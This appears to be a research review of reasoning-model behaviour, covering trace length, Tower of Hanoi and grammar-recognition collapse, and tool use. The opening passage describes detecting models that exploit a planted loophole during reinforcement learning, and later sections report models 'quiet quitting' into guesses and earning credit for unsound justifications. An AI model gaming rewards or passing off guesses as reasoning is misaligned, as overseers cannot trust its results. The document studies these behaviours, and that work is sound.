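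The detection method uses the model's average score before reinforcement learning as a threshold, on the assumption that the model wasn't cheating yet. A score above the threshold on hard problems counts as a sign of a shortcut. In one maths experiment, the method reached an F1 score near 1.0, against about 0.7 for a language model that read the traces. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. On code, the method scored 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

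Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could cross the threshold by overthinking rather than cheating. If training makes a model overthink, it will have the answer earlier relative to the length of its trace, which will raise its score. They suggest measuring this rise on questions known to have no loophole, but they didn't try it. A model that has become better at a type of problem without cheating might cause a false alarm for a similar reason.

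Changing the suspected clue is a more decisive test. If the problem ID contains a wrong number, a model that copies it gets the problem wrong, while a model that solves the problem still gets it right. Wang and colleagues used this test to label the cheating cases, but it works only when someone already suspects the loophole. To find an unknown one, they split responses into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem ID. That loophole had been planted, and loopholes that arise on their own may be harder to spot.

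The early right answers on GPQA are ambiguous in the same way. Qwen3 got 37% right without any reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. Cutting the reasoning traces short can't show whether those questions were easy for the model, it had memorized them, or it guessed well from the options.

### When extra steps help

Models write more on problems that are hard for them, so the frequency of wrong answers in long traces doesn't alone show that length does harm. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares traces that follow the same plan and differ only in how fully they write it out. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. With the plan held fixed, longer traces from reasoning models were only about half a percentage point less accurate on competition problems. Where longer traces helped, the extra text more often checked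 the result or substituted it back into the problem.

The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on how often the model solves the question. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solves. On questions that it sometimes solves, accuracy was highest when the reasoning trace was about as long as the model's usual correct traces, or slightly shorter, and fell when traces were shorter or longer than that.

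A reasoning trace can also be long because the model keeps starting again with a new approach. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that reasoning models often dropped promising approaches to hard maths problems too early, and that they switched approach more often when their answers were wrong than when they were right. Forcing a model to be brief may not stop it from dropping good approaches.

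Checks may be useful in training even when they don't change the model's answers later. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that checks mostly confirm the answer a model already has. But training on traces that include checks made models more likely to be right at the first attempt.

Trace length follows difficulty in some models but not others. On a task of matching maps to street photographs, *m2sv* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote steadily more as problems became harder for people, while two small fine-tuned Qwen models wrote about the same amount regardless of difficulty. Question length can exaggerate the link between trace length and difficulty, because people and models both take longer over longer questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*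 (2026) controls for question length and still finds a clear correlation between people's response times and the trace lengths of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On some problems, traces lengthen at first but then shrink as the problems get larger.

An unusually long trace is a sign of error only in some models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides each model's responses to competition problems into ten groups by length. For DeepSeek-R1, the longest responses were much more likely to be wrong. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth were 84.4% correct, a few points below its best group.

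In the train puzzles, GPT-5 mini produced both more correct rules and more case listings at a higher effort setting, but current models differ in what they gain from more effort. *CaveBench* (2026) gave two models the same 200 six-step questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. From low to high effort, the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's results also varied by question, rising from four to ten correct out of ten on driven pendulums but falling from seven to five on a question about stress in transparent materials.

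*TuringSpace* (2026), also from November, tested ten models on 125 interactive visual puzzles. At medium effort, models that reasoned longer on average tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.75. The stronger models did more of their reasoning on the hardest quarter of the puzzles, whereas the weaker ones reasoned almost as long on the easiest quarter as on the hardest. The pattern may not carry over to formulas or proofs, since the test covered only ten models and the tasks were visual.

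## Tower of Hanoi and grammar recognition as the problems grow

Some puzzles have long answers even for someone who knows the method. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models stop solving such puzzles altogether above a certain size, and that they reason less as they approach that size. Critics correctly replied that the largest puzzles exceeded the models' output limits or had no solution, but the failures began at smaller sizes, where neither objection applies.

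### A short method and a long answer

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, first move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves therefore doubles with each extra disk, plus one for the largest disk, which gives 2^n − 1. A program for this needs only a few lines:

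```
def solve(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(n, start, goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

Printing the moves takes much more space. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates about ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to print them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
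| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

### Where the models stopped

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Several of the Apple researchers had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers swap places along a line with one empty space. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. A program carried out every proposed move and accepted any valid solution, even an unnecessarily long one. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens and had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

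On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds fell to zero accuracy on large ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Their reasoning traces grew with the puzzle at first, then shortened near the size where accuracy collapsed, although most were far below the token limit. The traces shortened most for o3-mini and less for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this shortening as a fundamental limit on how these models' reasoning scales.

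### Did the models run out of space?

At ten tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can print the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

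That would explain incomplete lists, but not wrong moves near the beginning, because a list cut short only to save space would be correct up to the point where it stopped. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around the 40th or 50th of 255 moves, and with ten disks within about the first 100 of 1,023.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each request continuing from the position the model had reached. The model still struggled from about eight disks, and beyond that size it also used fewer tokens per request. The length of the full move list therefore can't fully explain the drop in token use. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse still, often moving disks legally back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

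### Crossings with no solution

The objection about river crossing was correct. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues included larger numbers and counted every attempt at those as a failure.

With a four-person boat, any number of pairs can cross by an easy method. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over, one pair at a time, so nobody is separated from their own agent. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved this reliably in the tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

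In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The models they tested mostly failed from three pairs on, which takes 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake around the fourth crossing. The impossible puzzles didn't cause the collapse, though they made the results look worse at large sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two-person boats, so not all reasoning models of the time failed this early.

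### Writing the program instead

Lawsen asked four models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. He concludes that the models understood the method and that the original test had mostly measured their ability to write out a long list of moves.

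Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting a model use a tool would reveal nothing about its reasoning, and compare the model to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Lawsen asked for the function itself, and a model has to state the method to write it. Their stronger point is that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. Hanoi is a textbook example of recursion, so a model that writes the program correctly may be remembering it.

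When Shojaee and colleagues included the recursive method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so their main difficulty was probably carrying out the steps. The researchers report the same result for checker jumping, but there they supplied a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends. Following that search by hand could take far more work than the solution itself, so this result is weaker evidence of whether models can follow fixed steps.

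### Small errors

Small errors may compound and cause the collapse here too, as Dziri and colleagues described for multiplication. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models had to give the first few moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks had randomly assigned labels, so that a memorised list wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model of small random errors that accumulate. The fit doesn't rule out other causes, but it agrees with the finding that wrong moves usually appear well before the end.

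Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time, but with 12 disks only 2% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues argue against one version of this explanation. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Random word choice therefore wasn't the main cause of the collapse, but a model can still make mistakes without it.

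Another of their observations is harder to explain with a steady error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but failed before the 50th move with 12. The recursive method starts a 12-disk puzzle by moving the top ten disks to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. The difference may be due to chance, or the model may have approached the puzzle differently when the solution looked too long, which would fit the shorter reasoning traces.

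Splitting a task into small pieces can help prevent errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used this approach to complete the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. An ordinary program would need far less computation, but the experiment used Hanoi as a test case for long tasks in general.

### Re-runs on newer models

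*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, but it solved Boolean satisfiability problems up to the sixth level. Solving those problems means setting each variable to true or false so that a set of conditions holds, which can require a difficult search but produces a short answer.

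Utsho and colleagues assume that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so they take sudden collapses as a sign of brittle heuristics. But their own formula for Hanoi predicts a sharp drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. They also used the same token budget at every level, so output limits may again have affected the largest puzzles.

### Recognising strings from a grammar

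A grammar puzzle can require a lot of work even when the answer is a single word. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, gave models a grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could generate the string. This is their smallest example:

```
S -> A B      C -> t43
A -> C D      D -> t51
B -> E F      E -> t66
              F -> t72
```

Starting from S, the solver replaces each capital letter according to the rules until only t-symbols remain. Here the only possible result is "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the answer for "t51 t43 t66 t72" is no. With an extra rule, D -> C D, the grammar would also generate "t43 t43 t51 t66 t72" and infinitely many longer strings.

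A standard method works upwards from short pieces of the string. It checks, for every way of cutting each piece in two, whether a rule can join the parts. A string of n symbols has (n³ − n) / 6 such cuts, which is 10 for four symbols, 286 for 12 and 20,825 for 50. Reasoning traces should therefore grow quickly with the length of the string.

Petty and colleagues tested eight models on 200 random grammars in April and May 2025. The grammars had up to 500 rules for joining symbols, and the test strings were up to 50 symbols long. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, o3, averaged 70.4%, compared with 59.2% for o4-mini and 53.9% for GPT-4.1. On the largest grammars, every model was close to chance or below it.

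The OpenAI models' token use peaked at about a tenth of the limit, on strings of roughly 4 to 12 symbols, and then fell as the strings grew longer. To find out why, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from features such as the string's length. This shift happened near the length at which token use peaked.

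The judge's labels matched those of human readers reasonably well, but it classified the type of reasoning without checking each step. Some derivations it counted as rule-based may have contained mistakes, so the counts probably overstate how often the reasoning was sound.

Guesses could also earn full credit. One model correctly rejected a string, but on the grounds that it lacked a certain symbol. That symbol wasn't in the grammar, so including it would have made the string invalid. Checking only the "yes" or "no" answer can't detect this kind of shortcut.

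OpenAI doesn't release the traces of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues infer from the falling token counts that these models also began to guess, which they call "quiet quitting". The inference is plausible because accuracy fell too, and a model that had found a faster valid method would have stayed accurate.

Giving up may be sensible on the hardest problems. Testing 500 rules at each of 20,825 cuts would take more than ten million checks, although a careful solver could skip most of them. Giving up is harder to justify at 12 symbols, with most of the token budget unused. The prompt required the model to end with "yes" or "no", so a model that stopped working on the problem was expected to guess.

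### Long calculations without a tool

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tried to measure how many exact steps a model can manage unaided. Their main test used puzzles in which the model must rearrange a sequence into a target order with a fixed set of operations. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 steps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. The researchers call the point where accuracy falls below 50% the deterministic horizon, and across 12 models it ranged from 19 to 31 steps.

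If every step were equally reliable, 78% at ten steps would imply 0.78³, or about 47%, at 30. Guo and colleagues therefore propose that the error rate rises along the way:

error at step d = starting error + (constant × d)

For GPT-4o, the starting error is about 2% and each further step adds about 0.1 percentage points. This fits all three figures well. The proposed cause is that attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back at earlier text, becomes less focused as the trace grows. But the measured loss of focus accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors. Puzzles with longer solutions also require more searching, so the added errors may not come only from carrying out more steps.

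Training a model on reasoning traces of the best length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and encouraging longer reasoning in the prompt added 0.8. With tools, models solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% without them. This is strong support for using a tool here, but the range of 19 to 31 steps won't apply to every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, managed over 100 moves of Tower of Hanoi, where each move follows from a simple rule.

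Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, found the same contrast in more recent models. Their task hides a formula made of many small terms. The model receives the first terms and 32 examples of the formula's output, and must find the next term out of 220 possibilities. To do so, it has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each example and remove it. With 127 known terms, about half are active in each example, which makes roughly 2,000 small calculations. These are the numbers of correct answers:

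| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors caused four of the six failures in Sol's last result.

Koplow and colleagues also tested whether two small Qwen models could follow a program without running it. After a model had solved one step with code, they left the working program in the conversation but no longer let the model run anything. On the next step, it scored under 1%, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. As with the Hanoi method in the prompt, having a correct procedure didn't enable the models to carry it out by hand.

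### What a test should ask for

A test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided must require every step. The full answer should fit comfortably within the output limit, and the designers should first confirm that the puzzle has a solution. Recording where the first mistake occurs is more informative than a single pass or fail, since one wrong move in 1,023 is very different from a wrong method. *LEAD* (2026) also uses Hanoi and checker jumping, and requires the model to write the resulting position after each move. Evaluators can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the disks.

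To test whether a model has a general method, researchers should ask it for a program and run that program on several problem sizes. For Hanoi, they should also change the rules, because the usual program is so familiar. If disks may not move directly between the first and third pegs, for example, the solution for n disks takes 3^n − 1 moves and needs a different recursion.

Asking for both a program and a list of moves is best when the purpose is to explain a failure. If the program is right and the list is wrong, the model probably made a mistake carrying out the steps. A correct list for three disks doesn't show that the model could solve the puzzle for ten. Someone who only wants the puzzle solved can let the model write and run a program.

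A yes-or-no answer to a grammar problem needs a justification that can be checked. When the answer is yes, the model can list the rules that produce the string for a checker to follow. In the form of grammar that Petty and colleagues use, a string of n symbols takes exactly 2n − 1 rule applications, so 50 symbols need only 99 lines. A "no" is harder to justify because the model has to rule out every derivation, so a program that recognises any string from the grammar would be more practical to check than a written proof.
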